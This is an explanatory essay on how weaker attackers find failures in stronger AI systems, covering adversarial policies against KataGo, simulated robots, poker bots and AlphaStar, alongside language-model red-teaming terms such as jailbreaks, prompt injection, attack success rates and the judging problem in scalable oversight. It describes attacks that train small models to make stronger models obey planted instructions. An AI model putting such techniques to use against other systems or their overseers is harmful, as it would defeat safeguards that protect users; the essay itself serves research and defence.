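# How weaker attackers find failures in stronger AI systems, from Go to language models

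## What does it mean for a weaker agent to break a stronger one?

An AI system can be far better at a task than its opponent and still lose to it repeatedly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a Go program that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo, an engine well above the level of any human player, even though most amateurs can beat the program. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model of about four billion parameters to make GPT-5.6-Terra, a far more capable OpenAI model, obey planted instructions. Given ten tries at each test case, the small model succeeded in 45% of them.

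Research on how weaker agents break stronger ones draws on game theory, computer security and the safety testing of language models. Its terms come from all three, and people do not always use them consistently.

### Attackers, targets and access

The target is the system under attack (the Go papers call it the victim). The attacker is whatever searches for the target's failures, which may be a game-playing program, a language model or a person. An adversarial policy is an attacking agent trained to make one opponent play badly, and it can act only through legal moves. In Go, that means placing a stone or passing.

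A "weaker" attacker can be either a specialist or a generally weaker model. A specialist has trained only to make targets fail and may be poor at everything else. The Go program and the four-billion-parameter model are both specialists. A generally weaker attacker is an ordinary model, less capable than the target overall, that has been instructed to attack but not trained to do so. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary models as attackers. They measured the capability gap between attacker and target as a difference in benchmark scores, chiefly on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. These scores are a poor guide to a specialist's ability to attack, because the benchmark does not test that skill.

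It also matters whether the target changes during the attack. A frozen target stays the same, while an adapting target retrains on the attacks found against it. Wang and colleagues assumed a frozen target, reasoning that developers commonly deploy a trained model with static weights (the learned numbers that determine what a network does). An attacker can lose ten thousand games to such a target and still face the same opponent in the next. *GPT-Red*, by OpenAI's Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), describes training an attacking model and a population of defending models at the same time, so that both sides adapt. The attacker earns reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn it for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

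Attacks also differ in how much the attacker can see of the target. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers, and gray-box if it falls in between. The Go experiments used gray-box access, meaning that the attacker could run KataGo's network on any board position but couldn't see its weights. This access is generous, since it lets the attacker check how KataGo's network would respond to a move before playing it, but anyone who can run a copy of the target has it.

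Yin and colleagues gave their attacker strict black-box access, meaning it could not see the target's weights or its logits, the numerical scores from which a language model picks its next word. Wallace and colleagues use the term more loosely. Their attacker often receives the probabilities the target assigned to its words, and sometimes a full record of what the target did.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and success rates

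Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, in order to learn about its failures. Red-teamers use mostly the same methods as hostile attackers.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model reads, such as a web page or a software tool's output, which the model then follows against the wishes of its user or developer. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim of a prompt injection, for instance by losing private data. Prompt injection works because the model receives trusted and untrusted text in one stream. Wallace and colleagues also call a user's message that overrides the developer's instructions a "direct" prompt injection, and reserve "indirect" for text planted by a third party.

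A conversation has no rules that determine a winner, as Go does, so these experiments need a judge, which is a model or program that decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can give the attacker feedback during the search and deliver the final verdict. Panfilov and colleagues used separate judges for these two jobs. The attacking model served as the judge during the search, and a judge that took no part in the attack scored the results afterwards. This separation is sensible because an attacker that uses a judge's scores to guide its search may find the judge's mistakes instead of the target's.

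The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack works, which means little unless the number of attempts is also given. ASR@k counts a case as a success if any of k attempts works. Yin and colleagues drew ten injected prompts for each test case and reported both ASR@1, the share of single prompts that worked, and ASR@10. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, ASR@1 was 18.3% and ASR@10 was 45.0%. If every attempt had an independent 18.3% chance, ten attempts would succeed about 87% of the time (1 − 0.817¹⁰). The actual figure is much lower because successes cluster in cases that are easy to break, while more than half of the cases withstood all ten attempts. Panfilov and colleagues generally report the best of up to 25 attempts.

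### Exploitability

Game theory offers an exact measure of how much a fixed strategy stands to lose. Take a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The value of the game, v, is the expected payoff to a player when both sides play optimally. The exploitability of a strategy σ is the best opponent's expected payoff against it, minus that value:

exploitability(σ) = [ max over all τ of u(τ, σ) ] − v

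Here u(τ, σ) is the expected payoff to an opponent who plays τ against σ, and v is the value of the game to that opponent. The τ that maximizes u(τ, σ) is the best response to σ. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines exploitability this way. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the shortfall over the two players, which gives the same number when both use the same strategy in a symmetric game. An optimal strategy has zero exploitability because no opponent can get more than v against it.

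Nobody can compute this maximum for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points by Timbers and colleagues' count. But the maximum over all attackers is at least as large as the result for any one of them, so for any attacker τ that somebody has built, u(τ, σ) − v is a lower bound on the exploitability of σ. If τ does better than v, the value of the game, then σ has a weakness at least as large as the difference.

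Suppose two Go players take each colour equally often, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. By symmetry, the value of the game is 0.5. If an attacker wins 97% of its games, the target scores 0.03 on average, so its exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

An attacker's failure does not show that the target is sound, because the search may have been poor. The same holds for language models. Panfilov and colleagues measure a target's vulnerability by the highest success rate that any of their attackers achieved, but an untried attacker might do better. Their measure is therefore a lower bound on vulnerability, and it is less certain than in Go because it depends on how accurately the judge identifies successful attacks.

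A highly exploitable program can still be a strong player. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but the strong program is plainly the better player. They suggest also asking how hard the exploit is to learn, for example how much training it takes. Wang and colleagues track the resources an attacker uses too, partly for a different reason. It would be odd to call it an attack if someone beat KataGo by training another copy of KataGo for longer, or by letting that copy search more deeply before each move.

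### A worked example

In rock-paper-scissors, a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, so the value of the game is 0. In this example, the target plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%.

Suppose the target plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a game. Always playing rock gains 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors loses 0.1. No mixture of the three can gain more than always playing paper, so the target's exploitability is 0.1. An attacker who had not worked this out, and tossed a coin between paper and rock, would gain 0.05 a game, which is a valid lower bound on the exploitability but only half its true value.

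Now let the target, "always paper" and "always scissors" play each other. The table shows each player's expected payoff per game.

| Player | Against the target | Against "always paper" | Against "always scissors" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | – | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Always paper | +0.1 | – | −1 | −0.9 |
| Always scissors | −0.1 | +1 | – | +0.9 |

"Always scissors" beats "always paper" every time but loses to the target, which loses to "always paper". This is non-transitivity, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The attacker, "always paper", comes last of the three by a wide margin, and its exploitability is 1, ten times the target's. It still wins an average of 0.1 a game against the target as long as the target's strategy stays the same.

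Wang and colleagues wanted evidence of such a cycle in Go because it would show that the attacker wins by exploiting a particular flaw, not by being a better player. Earlier work gave some reason not to expect one. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games such as Go have the geometry of a spinning top, where height represents strength in the ordinary, transitive sense and width represents the number of cycles at that strength. Wang and colleagues take this line of work to imply that play becomes more transitive as skill rises, so few weaker opponents should beat an engine as strong as KataGo. Their program is a counterexample, though an unusual one because it is itself far below the top level of play.

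Rock-paper-scissors also shows how a target can adapt to one attack and become vulnerable to another. Suppose the target responds to "always paper" by shifting a tenth of its play from rock to scissors, so that it now plays 30% rock, 30% paper and 40% scissors. "Always paper" now loses 0.1 a game, but "always rock" gains 0.1, so the target's exploitability is unchanged. Only playing each move a third of the time reduces it to zero. That strategy is easy to work out, but nobody knows the optimal strategy for Go.

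### Why one failure can be easier to find than good play

An attacker does not have to understand good play to beat a fixed opponent. It needs only one line of play that this opponent answers badly, and it can ignore every situation that the line never reaches, whereas a strategy that plays well against everyone needs a good answer to whatever an opponent might do. Timbers and colleagues formalize this by noting that once one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes a problem for a single agent. The opponent is then part of the environment, and the attacker can use standard reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to search for a line that wins.

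Wang and colleagues argue that KataGo was bound to have weak spots, since Go is too complex to play optimally, but that these might be very hard to find. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and this kind of training, called self-play, tends to expose and repair the easy exploits.

A weak attacker may also never start learning, because if every attempt against a strong target fails, every attempt earns the same reward of zero. Yin and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. In both the Go and language-model cases, the researchers avoided it with a curriculum, training the attacker against easier targets first and then against increasingly hard ones.

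### The overseer's problem

These results interest people who expect to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. People usually ask someone more expert to check doubtful work, but here there may be nobody more expert. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as how to supervise AI systems reliably when their capabilities may exceed the evaluator's. The AI company Anthropic expects that humans will eventually have to supervise models much smarter than they are, and has studied small models supervising stronger ones as a stand-in for that situation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

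If finding a system's failures takes less ability than matching its performance, an overseer might not need to be as capable as the system. A modest tool trained for the purpose could show where a superhuman system fails before anyone relies on it. The overseer would also have some advantages over an outside attacker, such as being able to freeze the system, run as many copies as the budget allows and inspect the weights. Panfilov and colleagues are less hopeful about human testers. They expect red-teaming to become a "weak-to-strong" problem as models improve, and ask how large the capability gap can get before human-style attacks stop working.

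These definitions raise two difficulties for an overseer deciding whether to trust a system. First, a successful attack establishes a lower bound on what is wrong with the system, but the overseer wants an upper bound, which no number of failed attacks can provide. Second, the overseer must be able to recognise a failure. This is easy when KataGo loses a game of Go, because the final score shows the loss. But when a system produces a long technical plan with a subtle flaw, a judge less capable than the system may approve the plan and record the attack that elicited the flaw as unsuccessful.

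## What was known about adversarial policies before the Go attacks?

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained the first adversarial policies to play sports against humanoid robots in a physics simulator, and some of these attackers won by falling over. Over the next three years, researchers tried several defences against such attackers and built better tools for measuring how exploitable a game-playing program is. By 2022 they had shown that self-play can leave serious weaknesses in a capable program, but they had not beaten a target clearly better than any human.

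### Robots that lose to a collapsed opponent

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that they downloaded from another team. That team had trained the robots by self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps. A timestep is one tick of the simulator, in which each robot picks an action. Each robot senses its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

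In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. Two other games are versions of sumo wrestling, one for humanoids and one for four-legged "ants".

The attacker started with random weights and learned by playing against a frozen target, with a reward only at the end of each game. It trained for about eight hours on four processor cores, playing 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the number used to train the target. Unlike the later Go attackers, it did no search and never ran the target's network to predict how the target would respond.

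In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker beats the runner in 47% of games. The attacker beat the same runner in 86%. It never stood up but dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacking goalkeeper in Kick and Defend never stood up either. In humanoid sumo, a player who falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three targets fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The other two lost 62% and 45% of games, less often than they lost to the best ordinary opponents. The attack worked poorly in sumo between ant-shaped players.

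The attacker's unfamiliar behavior, such as lying on the floor, does not by itself explain why it beat these robots in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. Gleave and colleagues also tested an opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no control over its body, and both won less than 1% of games in those two settings. In Kick and Defend, however, the same opponents won 30% to 50% of the time in some match-ups, which makes the attacker's success in that game less impressive.

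### What happens when the target cannot see the attacker

In the most informative experiment, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the same runner by replacing what it saw of the blocker's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The table gives the share of games the blocker won.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
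| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

The blindfold makes the runner do worse against an ordinary blocker, but against the attacker it turns a losing runner into one that wins 99% of games. The blindfold would not have helped if the attacker had been physically blocking the runner, so the attacker must win through what the runner sees. The attacker's body position is an input to the runner's network, and the attacker has found positions that make the network choose disastrous actions.

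The four results also form a cycle. The attacker beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, which beats the blindfolded runner, which beats the attacker. Gleave and colleagues found this surprising because football and sumo look like transitive games, in which professionals reliably beat amateurs. In decision theory, extra information never makes an ideal reasoner worse off on average, so it is also odd that being able to see the attacker made the runner lose most of its games.

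They also looked inside the targets. They fitted a statistical model to the activity of the target's network during normal play and asked how probable that activity was against other opponents. The attacker produced the least probable activity of all. I would not lean on this very heavily as an explanation,

 because the randomly moving opponent produced activity almost as improbable and hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend.

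Gleave and colleagues suspected that a target is easier to attack when the attacker controls more of what it sees. This fits the attack's poor results between ants, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe, compared with 24 for a humanoid, but the two bodies also differ in other ways. Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested the idea more cleanly in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. They took a simple two-player game where the attack had failed and added a channel that let the players send each other meaningless tokens. The channel changed nothing else, and a perfect player would ignore it, but the attack began to work when there were 50 or more possible tokens.

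### Retraining the target

The obvious defence is to train the target against the attacker. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Mixing ordinary games into the retraining helped, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before retraining.

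Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new attackers against them from scratch. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first attacker had won without contact. The researchers found this somewhat encouraging, because retraining seemed to have stopped attacks that work by confusing the runner and forced the attacker to interfere physically.

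A new attack is a much harder test than a replay of an old one. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that retraining targets against its attackers made them substantially more resilient to attackers trained with other algorithms. Czempin and Gleave point out that an earlier paper by Guo and colleagues, which had a similar finding, tested the retrained targets only against attackers built for the original ones. Such resilience is weak evidence that a retrained target would withstand a new attacker trained against it.

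### Exploiters as training partners

If training against one attacker is not enough, a developer can train against many. DeepMind did this on a large scale with AlphaStar, its program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. In a game with many strategies and counter-strategies, plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies, because a program that learns to beat its latest version may forget how to beat an older one. To avoid this, DeepMind trained a "league" of twelve learning agents, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

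Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained to beat everybody. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents, looking for flaws. Six "league exploiters" played against all past members of the league, looking for weaknesses the whole league shared. From time to time the training procedure reset the exploiters to an early network that imitated human play, which pushed them towards new exploits. An exploiter did not have to play well in general, as long as it exposed its opponents' weaknesses. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a summary for general readers, compares the exploiters to friends who help a player improve by exposing flaws.

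Training with exploiters seems to have made the main agents stronger. In a smaller version of the experiment, main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1540 on the Elo scale, which estimates strength from wins and losses. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. The full AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

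It is less clear how exploitable AlphaStar remained. The main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues read as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. But an exploiter can also do badly because it is poor at finding weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes exploiters that were trained towards specific goals and were much better at spotting weaknesses than the kind AlphaStar used, so AlphaStar's exploiters probably missed some. The games against people did not settle the question either. AlphaStar played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues say that these conditions did not directly measure how it would fare against someone who played it repeatedly to find its flaws. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz could still spot some flaws.

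Czempin and Gleave measured this in games small enough to repeat the attack many times. They trained each target against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, then froze the target and trained new attackers against it. In one game, Laser Tag, two players on a grid try to hit each other with beams. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million timesteps on average to come out ahead against targets that had trained by self-play for 25 million, and almost twice as long against targets that had trained with a population of 80.

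That is a small gain for the extra compute. Every opponent in the population trains for as long as the target does, so a population of 80 multiplies the defender's training compute by 81, while the attacker's only doubles. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained targets on average. Against the self-play targets, attackers' average results got worse after about 20 million timesteps, apparently because their training became unstable, so the undefended targets looked better under a long enough attack.

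The results were better in the second game, Simple Push, where one player tries to keep another away from a landmark without knowing which of two landmarks is the right one. A population of two opponents was enough to make the target significantly more robust, and larger populations were not noticeably better. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game has, and Simple Push has only a few. They also think the extra computation is often acceptable, since a defender may have far more computing power than an attacker and can limit how often outsiders query the system. Go has many strategies, so the Laser Tag result is probably a better guide to it.

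### Measuring exploitability in poker and Go

Poker researchers had approached the same problem by asking how close their programs, which were designed to approximate optimal play, came to it. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game with unrestricted bets and over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, calculating this exactly was as infeasible as in Go, so developers compared programs by playing them against each other.

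Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed a cheap substitute called local best response. It needs access to the target's strategy, meaning the probability with which the target would fold, call or raise with each hand it might hold. The method starts by treating all possible hands as equally likely. After each of the target's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to work out which hands have become more or less probable. It then looks just one action ahead, on the assumption that after this action nobody will bet again. The expected gain from a bet or raise of size a is

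U(a) = f·P + (1 − f)·[ w·(P + a) − (1 − w)·(c + a) ]

where P is the pot, f the probability that the target folds at once, w the probability of winning if it does not, and c the amount needed to call. Folding is worth zero. The method computes the value of calling in a similar way and picks whichever action is worth most.

This crude method beat some of the best poker programs of 2016 by large margins. The top three programs in that year's main computer poker competition had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another (the big blind is a forced bet that opens each hand). Lisý and Bowling tested two of those three, along with two older programs, and found that all four could lose more than 3 big blinds per hand. A player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75. Act1, the least exploitable of the four, had lost to Slumbot, another of the four, in the competition.

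Local best response can also fail to find large weaknesses. Against a program that tracked every card exactly but considered only a few bet sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand when restricted to those same sizes, even though a true best response under that restriction would have won 0.09. That result alone might have made the program seem safe, but when Lisý and Bowling allowed local best response 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2.4 big blinds per hand against the same program.

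Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rules with learning in a method called approximate best response. The attacker trains a neural network and uses it to guide a tree search, much as AlphaZero (DeepMind's self-taught program for Go, chess and shogi) does. When the search reaches the target's turn, it takes the move from the target's own policy. In small games where the exact answer is known, the method found about 95% or more of the exploitability of near-optimal strategies. It did less well in large-scale poker, where it won 1.26 big blinds per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot. Local best response won about 4 after Lisý and Bowling tuned it by hand to hold back in the first two rounds.

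In Go, they first attacked two programs built on AlphaZero's design that differed only in part of their training. The weaker program won 23% of its games against the stronger one. Yet the attacker beat the weaker program in roughly 20% of games and the stronger one in 40%, which suggests that a developer who chose the program that won more games would have chosen the more exploitable one. However, the attacker's win rates are only lower bounds on how exploitable each program is.

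Both searches had probably fallen well short of the achievable win rate. When Timbers and colleagues used a curriculum, starting against AlphaZero with one simulation per move and working up to 800, the attacker's win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues estimated from the same training curves that it was 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move.

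### Were the targets simply not good enough?

These results left room to expect that the problem would disappear in stronger systems. Wang and colleagues describe the robot targets as subhuman and note that in such games an attacker can often win by causing small changes in the target's actions. For example, a small change can make a humanoid robot fall over if it barely keeps its balance. In Go, the target chooses among separate moves, so a small change in its preferences usually leaves its move unchanged. The poker programs were much better at their game than the robots were at theirs, but they relied internally on a simplified version of it, and Lisý and Bowling traced much of their exploitability to that simplification.

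The attack on the AlphaZero replica was the strongest evidence that adversarial policies could beat capable systems. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 800 visits the replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. But the replica was proprietary, and the attack's 65% win rate could also have been achieved by a player that was better overall.

Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture also supported the sceptic's view, since it has few cycles among the best players. They reason that people enjoy games that reward practice and allow several viable styles of play, and that differences of style matter less as players improve.

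The paper proves only part of this picture, that long cycles exist. If players can exchange coded messages through their early moves, before the game is decided, then a large set of strategies can be built in which each one identifies itself, reads its opponent's identity, and looks up in a prearranged table which of them should win. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. In Go, players can encode at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on their own halves of the board, which yields a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These strategies are weak because they lose on purpose to some opponents, so the proof does not establish whether cycles exist among strong ones.

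The claim that cycles shrink near the top rests on experiments. For most of their games, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random seed of standard search programs, and played them against one another. They grouped the players that appear in an optimal mixture of the whole set into a first cluster, removed them, and repeated the process on the rest. Large clusters indicate many cycles. In the real-world games, the clusters were largest at middling strength and small near the top. However, the Go experiment used a 3×3 board, and the sampling method did not include training a player to beat a particular strong opponent.

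Even if this picture is right, a weak attacker can sometimes beat a strong target. The simplest version would rule that out, because every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, but Czarnecki and colleagues say that real games are not so orderly. They prove that a higher cluster of strategies does at least as well as a lower one when each side plays its best mixture, but an individual strong player can still lose to an individual weak one. They also warn that reinforcement learning may find very weak strategies that happen to beat the opponents it trains against, and give AlphaStar's exploiters as an example.

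The sceptic could therefore argue only that such exceptions would probably be rare or very hard to find among the best players. Testing this required an attack on a program that was beyond doubt superhuman. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, but their attack still beat it.

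## How did a program that loses to amateurs beat KataGo?

Wang and colleagues found two ways to beat KataGo. Their passing attack gets KataGo to end the game too early, but it stops working once KataGo looks even slightly ahead. Their cyclic attack gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and leave it open to capture. This attack usually works even when KataGo examines ten million positions before each move. Both attacks came from the same training method, a modified version of the one that produced KataGo.

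### Enough Go to follow the attacks

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

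A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules in these experiments, each player then scores a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point in a region that touches only their stones. Neither player scores for an empty region that touches both colours. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

People usually stop playing earlier than this. They agree on which stones are "dead", meaning the opponent could capture them if play went on, and remove those stones before counting.

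### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being the best, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo can play from the policy network alone, without looking ahead.

Normally it also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step walks down the tree from the current position until it reaches a new one, which the value network then evaluates. When it is KataGo's turn at a position x, the walk continues to whichever next position c has the highest score:

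V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average value of c and the positions examined beyond it, and p(c) is the policy network's probability for the move that leads to c. S is the number of positions the search has examined at and beyond a given point, and α sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same quantities to look for the move that is worst for KataGo.

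Suppose α is 1 and S(x) is 101. Move A has an average value of 0.6 and a policy probability of 0.5, and the search has examined 80 positions beyond it. It scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.66. Move B has an average value of 0.5 and a policy probability of 0.3, but the search has examined only 10 positions beyond it. It scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 10/11, or about 0.77, so the search examines B next. When the search ends, KataGo favours the move it examined most.

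Visits are the search steps KataGo takes before each move. More visits make it stronger, but the search still depends on the two networks. If the value network rates a lost position as won, the search may not correct the error until it looks far enough ahead to reach the loss.

KataGo learned by self-play, training its policy network to imitate the moves its search chose and its value network to predict the winner. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the version they attacked plays like a weak professional, becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, and at 512 visits would rate more than 600 Elo points above the best human. They got these figures by chaining results between different engines, which assumes that strength is transitive. Their own attack is an exception to that assumption, but nobody seriously doubts that KataGo with a few thousand visits plays better than any person.

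### Training the attacker

The attacker played all its training games against a frozen KataGo. In self-play, a program can learn from both sides' moves, but Wang and colleagues trained the attacker only on data from its own turns because they wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

They also changed the search to take the target's replies from the target's own policy network, as in Timbers and colleagues' method. On the attacker's turns, the search uses the formula above with the attacker's networks.

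This method predicts the replies KataGo would make without search, so it underestimates how well KataGo plays with search. Wang and colleagues also built a more accurate version that runs KataGo's full search at every simulated reply. That version multiplies the attacker's computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, so they relied mainly on the first version.

The attacker's network is small, requiring about a forty-eighth as much computation per position as the KataGo network it was attacking. It started from random weights because gray-box access ruled out copying KataGo's. Wang and colleagues also thought a random start would encourage the attacker to look for weaknesses, whereas a copy might just become a stronger Go player. KataGo's training method made it easier to start from random weights, because the network also learns to predict things such as who will own each point at the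 end, which it can learn even from games it loses.

The attacker also trained on a curriculum of progressively stronger versions of KataGo. KataGo's developers have released networks from throughout its training, so the attacker could start against an early, weak one and move to the next when the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. For the cyclic attack, it played eleven networks without search, then the strongest of them with 2 visits, 4 visits and so on up to 131,072. The threshold was 50% at first and 75% once KataGo began to search.

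### The passing attack

The first attacker trained only against KataGo without search, with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's own training used. It then won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network.

The attacker secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and scatters a few weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but it passes. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game. The attacker wins because it scores its corner, while the empty points in KataGo's much larger area touch stones of both colours and so count for neither player.

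In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move before passing, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it then passed and lost by about 86.

This weakness takes little skill to exploit. Wang and colleagues tried a few hand-written opponents, including one that placed stones at random. A KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to the random player. The strongest network was harder to beat but still lost 45% of its games as black to a program that played random moves around the edge of the board.

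### Was it only a technicality?

Go players objected as soon as the result appeared. In the LessWrong forum thread *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several pointed out that any human looking at the final board would say KataGo had won. Some argued that KataGo had learned to play by human conventions, but that the researchers had scored it by different ones.

The second claim is wrong. KataGo receives the current rules as an input, and it trained under many sets of rules, including the set used in these games at least as often as any other. Those rules automatically remove some dead stones, but only where the surrounding stones are so secure that the opponent could not capture them even with unlimited moves in a row. KataGo's area in these games was not that secure. The researchers had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents.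 One objector in the thread looked up the definition, withdrew the objection, and wrote that it was surprising that self-play had left such a weakness.

Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) add in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that KataGo has no inherent notion of how humans play Go. They think its safety under human scoring is mostly luck.

A stronger objection was that the policy network only suggests moves to the search, and once KataGo searches even a little, it finds that passing would lose. One participant in the thread said that David Wu, KataGo's creator, could reproduce the blunder with the network alone but not with even a tiny amount of search. The first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), had reported a win rate above 80% against KataGo when it searched enough to be nearly superhuman. Wang and colleagues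 later repeated the tests with settings closer to real match play. Using its most accurate model of KataGo, the attacker won 88% of games when KataGo's search was limited to 8 visits per move, but only 8% at 16 visits. The passing attack therefore exposed a flaw in KataGo's network but did not beat a superhuman player.

To remove the flaw before attacking again, the researchers patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 46% of its games against it, and it won all 1,000 test games against the attacker that had exploited the flaw.

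The patch introduced a new flaw by sometimes preventing KataGo from passing. Go has standoffs in which whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave the position alone. When the patched KataGo could not pass, it had to play there and lose its stones. Wang and colleagues discovered this when an attacker they had started from an early KataGo network learned to set up such standoffs. This attacker beat the patched program but lost to the original. Another attacker, which started from random weights, found a more serious flaw.

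### The cyclic attack

The cyclic attacker first builds a small group in an area that KataGo will come to control. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, often loosely, while KataGo plays elsewhere. Finally, the attacker fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures all of it.

The attack can develop slowly, as it did in one game that Wang and colleagues analysed against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. The attacker plays badly from the start, and KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker starts a small square of four stones that most players would consider dead. At move 74, it begins to use those stones to encircle a ring of KataGo's stones, which takes more than a hundred further moves. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring with a simple move that someone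 who had played for only a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere and loses the game.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of these games, often until one move before the capture. By then it is usually too late to save the ring. The attacker's estimates are less confident and change more gradually.

The capture changes the score enormously. In the sample games on the project's page *Cyclic attack*, where KataGo uses ten million visits, the attacker's wins are by 90 to 168 points. When the attack fails, the attacker has given up most of the board, and its two losses in the samples are by 128 and 283 points.

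Early in training, the attacker's wins followed no pattern that the team's Go expert could describe. By about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo's strongest network playing without search. It lured the network into forming a large group with few liberties and surrounded that group with distracting threats. The group was only sometimes a ring, and the trick almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Rings became the main method at around 270 million steps. The attacker began to beat KataGo consistently at 4,096 visits only at nearly 500 million steps, once it had learned to make its traps inescapable further ahead of the capture.

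Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Most of that compute went to running KataGo's search in the late stages of the curriculum. The total is large for an attack, about a hundred times what the passing attack used, and the attacker got its results by concentrating that compute on one opponent. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

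### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu has proposed an explanation, most fully in the discussion under the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count a group's liberties, the network could learn to pass a running total from stone to stone. If the count arriving from a stone's eastern neighbour is three and the stone has one liberty of its own, the network would pass a count of four to the west.

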